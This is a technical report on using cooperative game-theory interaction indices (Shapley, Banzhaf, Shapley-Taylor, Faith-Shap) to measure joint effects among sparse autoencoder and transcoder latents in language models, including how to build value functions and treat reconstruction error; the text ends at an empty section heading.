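# Measuring joint effects among sparse autoencoder features and transcoder latents

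## Latents, coalitions and joint effects

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are auxiliary neural networks that researchers train to make a language model's internal states readable. Each turns a dense vector of numbers into a short list of active units, many of which a person can label. For example, one unit in GPT2-small seems to respond to European surnames, mostly Polish ones. Researchers then combine these units into circuits, name several of them to explain an answer, or change several at once to alter what the model does. Whether that works depends partly on whether a group's effect equals the sum of its members' individual effects. Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players achieve together, has scores that measure how far a group's effect departs from that sum, and researchers have started to apply them to the units inside language models.

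### Activations, latents and dictionaries

A transformer language model keeps one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) and updates it layer by layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes two updates in each layer. The attention sublayer adds information from this token and earlier ones, and then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer adds the output of a feed-forward network that takes only this token's vector as input. Because both updates are added to the vector, its value at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the value of a vector at one site, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the output of one MLP, for one token of one prompt.

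The single coordinates of an activation, its neurons, tend to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for more useful directions. Its encoder maps the activation to a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each place in that list is a latent, and the number in it is the latent's activation. The decoder holds one fixed direction per latent, scales each direction by the latent's activation and adds up the results. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the outcome as an exact identity:

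x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, fᵢ(x) the activation of latent i, dᵢ its decoder direction, b a constant vector, and ε(x) the reconstruction error, defined as the part of x that the other terms don't reconstruct. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses the same decomposition with an approximation sign in place of the error term. It follows the usual conventions that the fᵢ are never negative, the dᵢ have length one, and there are far more latents than dimensions. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

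The error is too large to ignore. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter research model, with 64 latents per activation dimension, and the errors still made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, call the error "dark matter" because it may contain structure that no latent captures.

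The full set of latents for a site or a model is its dictionary. Many papers use "feature" instead of "latent". This report uses "latent" because the game-theoretic literature on explanation already uses "feature" for an input to a model.

### Transcoders

An SAE has its own input as its target. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and predicts that MLP's output. The architecture is otherwise much the same. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, latent i has an encoder direction eᵢ and a bias cᵢ, and its activation is

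zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

A transcoder predicts the MLP output as a constant plus the sum of its decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation zᵢ. The training loss is the squared distance between this prediction and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on the sum of the zᵢ. The reconstruction error is the true output minus the predicted one.

The change of target matters for tracing how one latent influences another. An SAE latent before an MLP affects an SAE latent after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so any measured strength of connection holds for only one input. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP, so the direct contribution of an earlier transcoder latent to a later one on the same token is the earlier latent's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. That dot product is the same for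 every input.

Transcoder latents do not seem to be harder to interpret than SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues tried to label 50 random latents of each kind from Pythia-410M without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents interpretable. Both the sample and the difference are small. Paulo and colleagues used a language model to write and score labels for latents from several models of up to two billion parameters, and found a clearer advantage for transcoders.

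In the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) of *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from Anthropic, each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder direction for each. The prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the latents of layers 1 to ℓ. This makes circuits much shorter, but CLTs take a lot of compute. Those for Claude 3.5 Haiku had between 300,000 and 30 million latents. CLTs also only approximate the original model. When the largest CLT for an 18-layer test model replaced all its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. These were prompts that the original model got right without being very confident.

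### Why latents come in groups

Marks and colleagues built circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the task of continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, where a circuit of raw neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. (The comparison flatters the latents somewhat, as the paper concedes, because some of the 100 nodes are reconstruction errors, each of them a whole vector.)

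The same paper describes editing a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person inspected the latents in the classifier's circuit and removed those related to gender. On balanced data, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, and the share of outputs that matched gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. Steering instead adds decoder directions to an activation, often several at once, to push the model towards some behaviour.

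The members of a group act jointly, but researchers usually select them one by one. Marks and colleagues, for instance, estimate the effect of each node separately and keep the nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold. They then test the finished circuit as a whole, which shows how much of the behaviour it accounts for but not which members depend on each other.

Because an SAE's decoder is linear, removing latents A and B together changes the activation by exactly the sum of the changes from removing each alone. Their effects on behaviour may not add up this way, because the activation then passes through MLP nonlinearities, attention patterns, and normalization steps that divide a vector by its own size. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, prove that effects on behaviour add up exactly whenever the measured behaviour is an affine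 function of the activation (a constant plus a weighted sum of its coordinates) over the tested states, but training an SAE does not make the rest of the model affine.

A single downstream neuron can make the effects of two latents non-additive. Suppose the neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), where a is 1 if latent A is present and 0 otherwise, and b is defined the same way for latent B. The neuron outputs 1 when both latents are present and 0 in every other case. A researcher who added each latent separately to an activation that had neither would see no effect and conclude that both are irrelevant.

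### Coalitions, value functions and the Shapley value

Studying such cases in general requires measuring the model's behaviour for every combination of latents. In game theory terms, the latents under study are the players, and a coalition S is a subset of them that the researcher leaves in place while removing the others. The value function v(S) gives the measured behaviour for each coalition.

Ma and colleagues construct it as follows. On a given prompt they take the 16 latents with the largest activations at one layer and token. They subtract the contributions fᵢdᵢ of all 16 from the activation. What remains, h⁰, includes the reconstruction error and every latent outside the chosen 16, and it stays fixed throughout. For each coalition they add back the members' contributions,

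h(S) = h⁰ + Σ fᵢdᵢ, with the sum over the latents i in S,

run the rest of the model from h(S), and record one number. That number might be the gap in log-probability between two candidate next words. With all 16 latents back in place, h(S) is the original activation and v(S) the original behaviour. Sixteen latents have 65,536 coalitions; Ma and colleagues sample 384 of them per prompt.

A value function v of this kind is defined for one prompt, one measured behaviour and one way of removing latents. Changing any of these changes v and every score computed from it.

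The best-known such score is the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Let the players join one at a time in some order, and note how much v changes when player i joins. The average of this change over all possible orders is i's Shapley value. For n players this comes to

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

with the sum over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The Shapley values of all players add up to v(all) − v(none), which is much of their appeal: they share out the whole effect and leave nothing over. With two players, as the game theorist Sergiu Hart notes, the rule amounts to giving each player its own value plus half of the surplus v(AB) − v(A) − v(B), when v(none) is 0.

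For the neuron above, v(none) = v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 1. A adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. By symmetry, B's is also 0.5. Both values are also 0.5 in a model where each latent adds 0.5 regardless of the other, and in a model where either latent alone gives 1 and the second adds nothing.

| Case | v(none) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Shapley values of A, B | v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none) |
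|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |

Removing A from the intact model eliminates the behaviour in the first case, halves it in the second and leaves it unchanged in the third. Someone who knew only the two Shapley values would predict that it halves in all three cases.

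Language has many examples of the first kind. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) give the idiom "break a leg", whose meaning does not follow from "break", "a" and "leg". They measured interactions between words rather than latents, and found that pairs of words inside such expressions interact more than average pairs in BERT, a model that fills in masked words. In GPT-2 this held only at longer distances.

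### Second differences and dividends

The last column of the table is the second difference of A and B. It generalises to any background, that is, any coalition S of other latents already in place. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give the standard definition:

Δᵢⱼv(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

A positive value means that the presence of i increases j's contribution, and a negative value means that it reduces that contribution. Swapping i and j does not change the value.

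The background matters because two players can be additive on their own but interact when a third is present. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes this point when introducing the same quantity. Suppose A and B each add 0.5, C alone adds nothing, and having all three present adds an extra 1. The second difference of A and B is then 0 on the empty background and 1 on the background {C}. A researcher who tested the pair only with C removed would report no joint effect, while one who tested it only in the intact model would report a large effect and might attribute it to A and B alone.

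Dividends sort this out. The dividend of a set T, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi and also has the name Möbius coefficient, is the part of v that belongs to exactly T and to none of its smaller subsets:

m(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) v(L), with the sum over all subsets L of T.

For any value function v, v(S) is the sum of the dividends m(T) over all subsets T of S. For a pair, m(AB) is the second difference on the empty background. In the three-latent example, m(A) = m(B) = 0.5, m(ABC) = 1, and the other dividends are 0, so the whole bonus is assigned to the triple.

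Both of the other quantities can be calculated from the dividends. The second difference of i and j on background S is the sum of the dividends of every set made of i, j and some subset of S, a relation that *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) states for groups of any size. On the background {C}, this gives m(AB) + m(ABC) = 0 + 1, as expected. The Shapley value splits each dividend evenly among the members of its set, a result that *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) credits to Harsanyi's 1963 work. This split loses the information in the table because it adds a latent's own dividend to its share of any joint one. When both latents are needed, the only dividend is m(AB) = 1, and each latent gets half of it. When either suffices, the dividends are 1, 1 and −1, and each latent gets 1 minus a half, which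 is the same value.

A full list of dividends has one entry per coalition, and a single pair among 16 latents has 16,384 possible backgrounds. An interaction index is a rule that condenses these second- or higher-order differences into one score for a pair or larger set, and several competing rules exist.

The open problem is to compute such scores for the latents of a real dictionary with a feasible amount of computation and in a way that reflects the model itself. A dictionary of 30 million latents has about 450 trillion pairs, not counting triples or backgrounds. Each latent is active only in some contexts, with on the order of a hundred active per token in the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, so most pairs have no joint effect to measure on most prompts. The reconstruction error carries part of the model's computation but doesn't belong to any latent, so every value function must specify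 how to treat it.

Ameisen and colleagues already connect latents in attribution graphs, whose edges are linear effects computed for a single prompt. Their method makes these effects linear by holding attention patterns and normalization denominators fixed. Interaction scores measure how far joint effects in the model differ from the sum of individual effects, and it is unclear how much of that difference, if any, the edges can reveal.

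## The main interaction indices and how they differ

For a pair of latents, the four best-known interaction indices are all weighted averages of the second difference over backgrounds. They differ only in how much weight they give each background, which depends only on the background's size. The choice of weights can change the sign of the score.

### Four weighted averages

Suppose there are n latents under study, and a background S contains b of the n − 2 latents other than i and j. C(n, k) stands for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each index multiplies Δᵢⱼv(S) by a weight w and adds up the results over all backgrounds:

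- Shapley interaction index: w = b! (n − b − 2)! / (n − 1)!
- Banzhaf interaction index: w = 1 / 2^(n − 2)
- Shapley-Taylor index of order 2: w = 2 / [n · C(n − 1, b)]
- Faith-Shap of order 2: w = 6 · (b + 1)! (n − b − 1)! / (n + 1)!

Each index's weights are positive and sum to 1. "Order 2" means the index scores single latents and pairs but no larger sets. Changing the maximum order does not change a pair's Shapley or Banzhaf score.

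According to Tsai and colleagues, who introduced Faith-Shap, the game theorists Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens derived the first two indices from axioms in 1999. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal introduced the third in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2020).

Three of the formulas correspond to simple random procedures for choosing the background on which the second difference is taken. For the Shapley interaction index, i and j are fused into one player, all players join in random order, and the background is the set that joined before the fused player. Every background size from 0 to n − 2 is equally likely. For Shapley-Taylor, i and j join separately and the background is the set that joined before both of them, so it tends to be small. For Banzhaf, each other latent is included independently with probability 1/2, so every background is equally likely and most contain about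 half of the other latents. Faith-Shap, which comes from a regression, favours medium-sized backgrounds, though less strongly than Banzhaf when there are many latents.

Take four latents with dividends m(A) = 1, m(AB) = 2 and m(ABCD) = 3, and all others 0. A alone produces 1, A and B together produce 3, and all four produce 6. The second difference of A and B is 2 on the empty background, on {C} and on {D}, and 5 on {C, D}. Putting n = 4 into the formulas gives these scores:

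| Index | Weight on the empty background | Weight on {C} and on {D}, each | Weight on {C, D} | Score of AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 | 2/10 | 3/10 | 2.9 |

### The same scores as sums of dividends

Dividends make the comparison easier. Suppose each latent other than A and B is kept independently with probability x. A dividend on A, B and s other latents contributes to the second difference only when all s are present, which happens with probability x^s, so the expected second difference is the sum of these dividends, each multiplied by x^s. In the example it is 2 + 3x².

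Each index then amounts to a choice of how to weight x, and Tsai and colleagues collect the results as integrals. The Shapley interaction index averages over all x between 0 and 1 equally, and Banzhaf sets x to one half. Shapley-Taylor averages with density 2(1 − x), which favours small x, and Faith-Shap with density 6x(1 − x), which peaks in the middle. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) states more generally that every index in the broad family of cardinal-probabilistic indices is an average of this kind over some distribution of x.

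Averaging x^s under each choice gives the weight of a dividend on the pair plus s further latents:

| Further latents s | Shapley: 1/(s + 1) | Banzhaf: 1/2^s | Shapley-Taylor: 1/C(s + 2, 2) | Faith-Shap: 6/[(s + 2)(s + 3)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.067 | 0.00006 | 0.008 | 0.022 |

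The row for s = 2 reproduces the example. The pair's own dividend of 2 counts in full, and the four-way dividend of 3 adds 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.9, depending on the index. The dividend m(A) is left out because it is not a joint effect.

If no set larger than a pair has a nonzero dividend, all four indices are equal. With only three latents, Shapley-Taylor is the only one that can differ. The scores diverge more with larger groups. The last row is for a pair among 16 latents. Its entries are also the weights each index gives to the background in which all 14 other latents are present. The full model's behaviour enters the average only through that background, and Banzhaf gives it almost no weight.

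### What the axioms guarantee

All four indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Linearity means that if one behaviour is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. A pair's score for the difference between two logits is therefore its score for the first logit minus its score for the second. Symmetry means that latents with interchangeable effects get equal scores. Under Dhamdhere and colleagues' version of the dummy axiom, a latent that adds the same amount to every coalition gets a score of zero in every pair.

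These properties leave many indices possible, so each proposal adds something further.

| Property | Shapley | Banzhaf | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity, symmetry, dummy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Recursion | yes | yes | no | no |
| Generalised 2-efficiency | no | yes | no | no |
| Efficiency | no | no | yes | yes |
| Interaction distribution | no | no | yes | no |
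| Scores of all orders solve one regression | no | no | no | yes |

Recursion ties the pair score to the scores of single latents: it equals i's value in the game where j is always present, minus i's value in the game where j is always absent. In the example, A's Shapley value is 4 if B is always present and 1 if B is always absent, which gives 3 again. (The Banzhaf value of a latent is its average contribution over all coalitions of the others, each with equal weight, and the same subtraction gives 3.75 − 1 = 2.75.)

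Generalised 2-efficiency means that if a researcher treats latents i and j as one unit, the unit's Banzhaf score with a third latent k is the sum of the scores of the pairs ik and jk. This would be convenient for anyone who groups near-duplicate latents.

Efficiency requires the scores of all single latents and pairs to add up to v(all) − v(none), which is 6 in the example. The Shapley values of the four latents already add up to 6, so including the pair scores, which total 8, brings the sum to 14. Shapley-Taylor reaches 6 by giving A a score of 1, AB 2.5, each of the other five pairs 0.5, and B, C and D 0. The interaction distribution axiom requires these scores because it keeps joint effects out of the scores of single latents and assigns the effects of larger groups to the pairs. Faith-Shap also reaches 6, but it gives AB 2.9, each other pair 0.9, A 0.4, and B, C and D −0.6 each, even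 though none of those three has any effect alone.

The developers of the two newer indices disagree about which extra property is natural. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that without efficiency the Shapley interaction index inflates joint effects. If n latents produce 1 together and any smaller group produces nothing, the Shapley pair scores total n/2, while the Shapley-Taylor ones total 1. In a model of three latents that each add 1 and jointly add a further c, each pair gets c/2 under Shapley and c/3 under Shapley-Taylor. One could restore the correct total by subtracting half of each latent's pair scores from its Shapley value, but the main effects then come to 1 − c/6, which is negative for c above 6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which does not follow from its own definition.)

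Tsai and colleagues accept the case for efficiency but reject the interaction distribution axiom. Under Shapley-Taylor of order 2, a single latent's score is its effect with all the others removed, so its effects in larger coalitions can't change that score. They judge scores by how well they predict v. For the coalition ABC in the example, whose true value is 3, the relevant Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 4.5 and the Faith-Shap scores to 3.9.

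Efficiency seems less important for latents than this debate suggests. Researchers need it to divide a total effect among latents and pairs, but not to find out whether one latent's effect depends on another. For that second purpose, inflation matters mainly when comparing the sizes of pair scores and individual scores.

### Scores that disagree in sign

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which the choice of index matters more. Eleven people can work on a task that needs at least two of them, so one person or none produces 0. A group of two or more produces its size minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because people get in each other's way. For any two people, the second difference is 1.9 on the empty background, −1.1 on each of the nine backgrounds with one other person, and −0.1 on each of the remaining 502.

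Shapley-Taylor puts 18 per cent of its weight on the empty background and gives the pair a score of +0.1. The Shapley interaction index gives exactly 0, Faith-Shap −0.091 and Banzhaf −0.113. Tsai and colleagues regard the negative scores as correct, since pairs do reduce output in nearly every group. But someone interested in what starts the task would want to know about the 1.9, and none of the four scores shows both that value and the reductions.

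Averaging can also hide a joint effect completely. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the majority function, which is 1 when at least half of the players are present and 0 otherwise. With three players, the second difference of any pair is 1 when the third player is absent and −1 when it is present. The Shapley interaction index weights the two cases equally and gives 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues count this against the index, but Banzhaf and Faith-Shap also weight the cases equally with three players and give 0. Shapley-Taylor gives 1/3, only because it puts more weight on the case where the third player is absent. A score of zero is therefore poor evidence that two latents are additive, and a researcher who has the separate second differences should also look at their spread.

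Scoring only pairs loses information that scores for larger sets would supply. *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (2016) gives an inverse formula that recovers v exactly from the Shapley interaction indices of sets of every size. For the three-player majority function, the missing information is in the triple, whose index is −2. There are usually too many larger sets to score them all, so this loss is hard to avoid in practice.

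Which index to use depends on the question:

- The Shapley interaction index answers how much A's Shapley value would change if B went from always absent to always present.
- Banzhaf answers how large the joint effect is, on average, when a coin toss decides whether each other latent stays.
- Shapley-Taylor answers how much of the total effect to assign to the pair after each latent has received credit for what it does alone.
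- Faith-Shap answers what coefficient the pair should have in a model of single and pair effects that approximates v as well as possible and is exact for the empty and full coalitions.

### Regression and variance shares

Faith-Shap takes its name from this last property. Choose one coefficient for each latent and each pair, and predict v(S) by adding up the coefficients of every latent and pair contained in S, plus a constant. Then minimise the squared error over all coalitions, with some weight on each. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap results if the weight on a coalition of size k is proportional to

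1 / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

for k from 1 to n − 1, and infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces an exact fit there. Applied to single latents only, the same regression gives the ordinary Shapley value.

When the regression weights every coalition equally, the pair coefficients are the Banzhaf interaction indices. The single-latent coefficients are no longer Banzhaf values, because the regression adjusts them for the pairs. Tsai and colleagues call the full set of coefficients Faith-Banzhaf. In practice, one fits such a regression to sampled coalitions, which makes it feasible to estimate pair scores when n is too large to run every coalition.

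Equal weighting also links the Banzhaf index to Fourier analysis. Code each latent as uᵢ = +1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent, and let each be present independently with probability one half. The pairwise Fourier coefficient of i and j is the average of v(S) · uᵢ · uⱼ over all coalitions. On any fixed background, the four combinations of i and j are equally likely. The product uᵢuⱼ is +1 when both or neither are present and −1 when only one is, so the average over the four is a quarter of the second difference. Averaging over backgrounds as well gives

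cᵢⱼ = ¼ · (average of Δᵢⱼv(S) over all backgrounds) = ¼ · (Banzhaf interaction index of i and j)

In the example, c_AB is 2.75 / 4 = 0.6875. Ma and colleagues prove a general version in which each latent is present with probability p and the factor of 1/4 becomes p(1 − p). Changing p also changes how often each background occurs. At p = 0.75, C and D are present together more often, so the averaged second difference of A and B rises from 2.75 to about 3.69.

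The Fourier form is useful because, under independent inclusion, the products of the uᵢ are uncorrelated. The variance of v over coalitions is therefore a sum in which each non-empty set contributes its squared coefficient. In the example, the variance is about 2.78, of which single latents account for 70 per cent, pairs for 23 per cent, and the triples and the quadruple together for the remaining 6 per cent or so.

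Ma and colleagues define their additivity residual, SAR, as the share of variance above a chosen order. In the example, it is about 0.30 for single effects alone and 0.06 once pairs are included. SAR equals one minus the coefficient of determination of the best fit of that order. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* had already derived this quantity for games in general. Pair scores alone are not enough to calculate SAR, because higher-order terms can change without altering any lower coefficient, so Ma and colleagues keep a separate set of coalitions for testing.

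These variance shares don't carry over to the Shapley weighting. The regression weights above favour very small and very large coalitions, so a coalition that contains one latent is more likely to contain another. With 16 latents, if a coalition drawn in proportion to these weights contains A, it also contains B about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under independent inclusion. The code u_A then correlates with u_B and with products of three codes, so terms share some of the variance and the squared coefficients no longer add up to the total. One can still compute Shapley-type scores from the same v, but they don't measure how much of the behaviour is additive.

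### The precedent: interactions between words

Researchers have applied these indices to language models mainly with words or tokens as players. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied a convolutional network that rates the sentiment of film reviews, removing a word by setting its embedding to zero. Across a hundred test examples, the largest pair scores included cases of negation. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", one pair accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the model's output. In a model that answers questions about a passage, pair scores linked words in the question to words in the text, such as "percentage" to "percent". Because the exact formula evaluates every subset, the researchers first used a single-word attribution method to shortlist influential words. Such a shortlist can miss words, or latents, that matter only in combination.

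Tsai and colleagues applied Faith-Shap to a version of BERT trained on film reviews. The word pair "never forgot" scored 0.818 towards a positive rating, and "only good", from a review of a poor film, scored −0.375. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often Faith-Shap identifies sensible pairs.

Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, estimated Shapley-Taylor scores for pairs of tokens in GPT-2 and BERT, using 20-token sequences from across a corpus of Wikipedia text. Scores were lower when the two tokens were further apart or further from the predicted token. After the researchers controlled for both distances, tokens in the same multiword expression interacted more than average in both models. Idioms such as "close call" scored higher than phrases such as "near miss", whose words keep their usual meaning.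 This suggests that the effect reflects meaning and not just how often words occur together.

The results on syntax are weaker. In GPT-2, tokens closer together in the parse tree interacted more in every comparison that reached statistical significance, but the correlations were only about −0.05 to −0.09. In BERT, some correlations were positive and others negative. In the 2024 preprint of the same study, Singhvi and colleagues used sequences of 50 tokens and found the stronger link to syntax in BERT. Because the difference between the models reversed between the two versions, it needs replication before anyone builds on it.

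Both versions of the measure also discard information that would matter for latents. The score is the length of the second difference of the model's whole output vector, divided by the length of the unablated output. Length has no sign, so the score cannot distinguish two tokens that need each other from two that duplicate each other. Singhvi and colleagues did not consider interactions between a model's internal features, and they suggest that future work draw on knowledge of the model's architecture.

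## Removing a latent, and what to do with the reconstruction error

Every interaction index is defined for a given value function v. When the players are latents, a researcher has to construct v first, and reasonable constructions can give very different joint effects for the same two latents, such as 0.5 under one and 0 under another. The result depends largely on how the researcher handles the reconstruction error and what value they assign to an absent latent.

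### Building the value function

The researcher first chooses a site in the model and one or more token positions. Ma and colleagues edit one layer at one position. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, remove a latent at every position except the first. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image encoder, removes it from every token of the image. A single-position edit leaves the same content at other positions, where later attention layers can still read it. Editing all positions removes more of that content, but it treats the latent's activations on several tokens as a single unit, so any joint effect between those activations counts as part of the latent's individual effect.

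Ma and colleagues take the 16 latents with the largest activations, but a latent that contributes a lot to the activation may not have a large effect on the output. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the latent ranked first by statistical importance barely changed this probability, while zeroing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked the example after their main analysis, so it shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

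Written as a single subtraction, with N for the set of chosen latents, Ma and colleagues' edit is

h(S) = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, with the sum over the latents in N that are not in S.

The encoder runs once, on the unedited activation, and the fᵢ keep those values for every coalition. Some SAEs work on rescaled activations. The image-encoder SAEs, for example, subtract a mean from each token and divide by a constant, so a latent's contribution has to be multiplied by that constant to convert it to the model's units.

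The model then runs on from h(S), and the researcher records one number, commonly the logit difference between a right and a wrong continuation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, prefer it to accuracy because it also detects components with a small but consistent effect. Probabilities are harder to use because they add a nonlinearity of their own. Suppose there are only two candidate words, their logits are equal when A and B are absent, and each latent adds 2 to the first word's logit. The second difference in logits is 0. The first word's probability is 0.50 with neither latent, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the second difference in probability is −0.28, an interaction that comes entirely from using probability as the readout.

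### Keeping the error or dropping it

The subtraction above leaves the reconstruction error in the activation, along with every latent outside N. The alternative is to build the activation from the retained latents alone. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, a paper mainly about selecting variables in statistics, write this as a restriction operator:

R_S(h) = D(M_S E(h))

Here E is the encoder, M_S sets every latent outside S to zero, and D is the decoder. The players are all the latents in the dictionary. If a researcher instead chooses 16 latents as players and decodes only those, the activation also loses every other active latent, so there are three constructions to compare.

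| Construction | Error | Latents outside N | Activation when all of N is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract what is left out | kept | kept | the original activation |
| Drop only the error | dropped | kept | the SAE's full reconstruction |
| Decode only what is retained | dropped | dropped | the decoder bias plus the contributions of N |

Only the first construction reproduces the model when every player is present. In the other two, v(all) and all the differences that an index averages describe the behaviour of a different network.

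To see the effect on a score, suppose the activation is a single number h and the readout is max(0, h − 1). Latents A and B each add 0.6 to h, and the reconstruction error adds 0.5.

| Coalition | h with error | v with error | h without error | v without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
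| Second difference | | 0.5 | | 0.2 |

Dropping the error reduces the joint effect from 0.5 to 0.2, but it can also increase it. With an error of 0.9, dropping the error raises the joint effect from 0.1 to 0.2. With an error of 1 or more, the readout is already above its threshold before either latent is added, so A and B are exactly additive in the real model, and dropping the error creates an interaction that the model doesn't have.

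Dropping the error can also change which latents look redundant. MinShap replaces the Shapley average with the smallest contribution a latent makes to any coalition, and classifies the latent as redundant if that minimum is zero. This is valid only if a latent that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. Zheng and Raskutti find this plausible for SAE latents, which they expect to be roughly additive, but accept that interactions can break it. In the example without the error, A adds nothing alone but 0.2 once B is present. The condition fails, and MinShap would classify both latents as redundant even though together they produce the whole output. With the error kept, A adds 0.1 alone and 0.6 after B, so neither latent looks redundant.

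(Zheng and Raskutti also define v as an average over inputs, where Ma and colleagues define it for one prompt. Since the indices are linear, a pair's score in the averaged game is the average of its scores on the separate inputs, and positive and negative joint effects can cancel.)

Ma and colleagues keep the error so that the full coalition matches the model and they can compare different SAEs on the same original activation. The main argument against keeping it is that the error may contain some of the same information as the latents, in which case the model still has that information after the latents are removed.

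Makelov and colleagues tested for both problems on indirect object identification, the task of continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, they replaced activations in groups of attention heads with their SAE reconstructions to test whether the latents are sufficient for the task. They also replaced each activation with the sum of its reconstruction error and its average activation over the task's prompts. If performance falls less than it does with the average alone, the error holds information about the task. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts did well on both tests, and SAEs trained on general text did poorly on both. With the general-text SAEs, dropping the error damages the full coalition, where every latent is present, while keeping it leaves task information in the empty coalition, where every latent is removed.

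Marks and colleagues had a more encouraging result for keeping the error. In Pythia-70M, they eliminated performance on subject–verb agreement by removing a few nodes of their circuits, even with every SAE error left in place. How much the error can compensate for missing latents therefore seems to depend on the task and the dictionary. It is worth checking this directly before computing any interactions, by removing all the latents at the site and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

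On balance, keeping the reconstruction error is the better default for questions about the original model, because the other methods score a model that is missing part of its activation.

### The error as a player

A third treatment makes the error a player, E, that can be present or absent like any latent. Marks and colleagues already give errors their own nodes in circuits. In the example, the only nonzero dividends are m(AB) = 0.2, m(AE) = m(BE) = 0.1 and m(ABE) = 0.3. The joint effect of A and B is 0.2 on the empty background and 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 on the background {E}, matching the two earlier answers. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 0.35, which is not the joint effect in either the model or its reconstruction.

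The score for A and the error, E, is easier to interpret. Adding E raises A's contribution by 0.1 when B is absent and by 0.4 when B is present, so the Shapley interaction index is the average, 0.25. Such a score measures how much a latent's effect depends on content outside the dictionary, but it can't identify that content. The error may be the sum of many missing latents, and A might reinforce some of them and suppress others. The score also depends on the dictionary, because a larger one might represent part of the error as latents, and part of the score might shift to A's interactions with them.

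The third difference of A, B and the error E may be the most useful term in practice. On any background S, it equals the joint effect of A and B with the error present minus their joint effect with the error absent. A researcher can compute it by running every coalition twice, once with the error and once without. If it is small, keeping or dropping the error hardly matters for that pair.

### What the error contains

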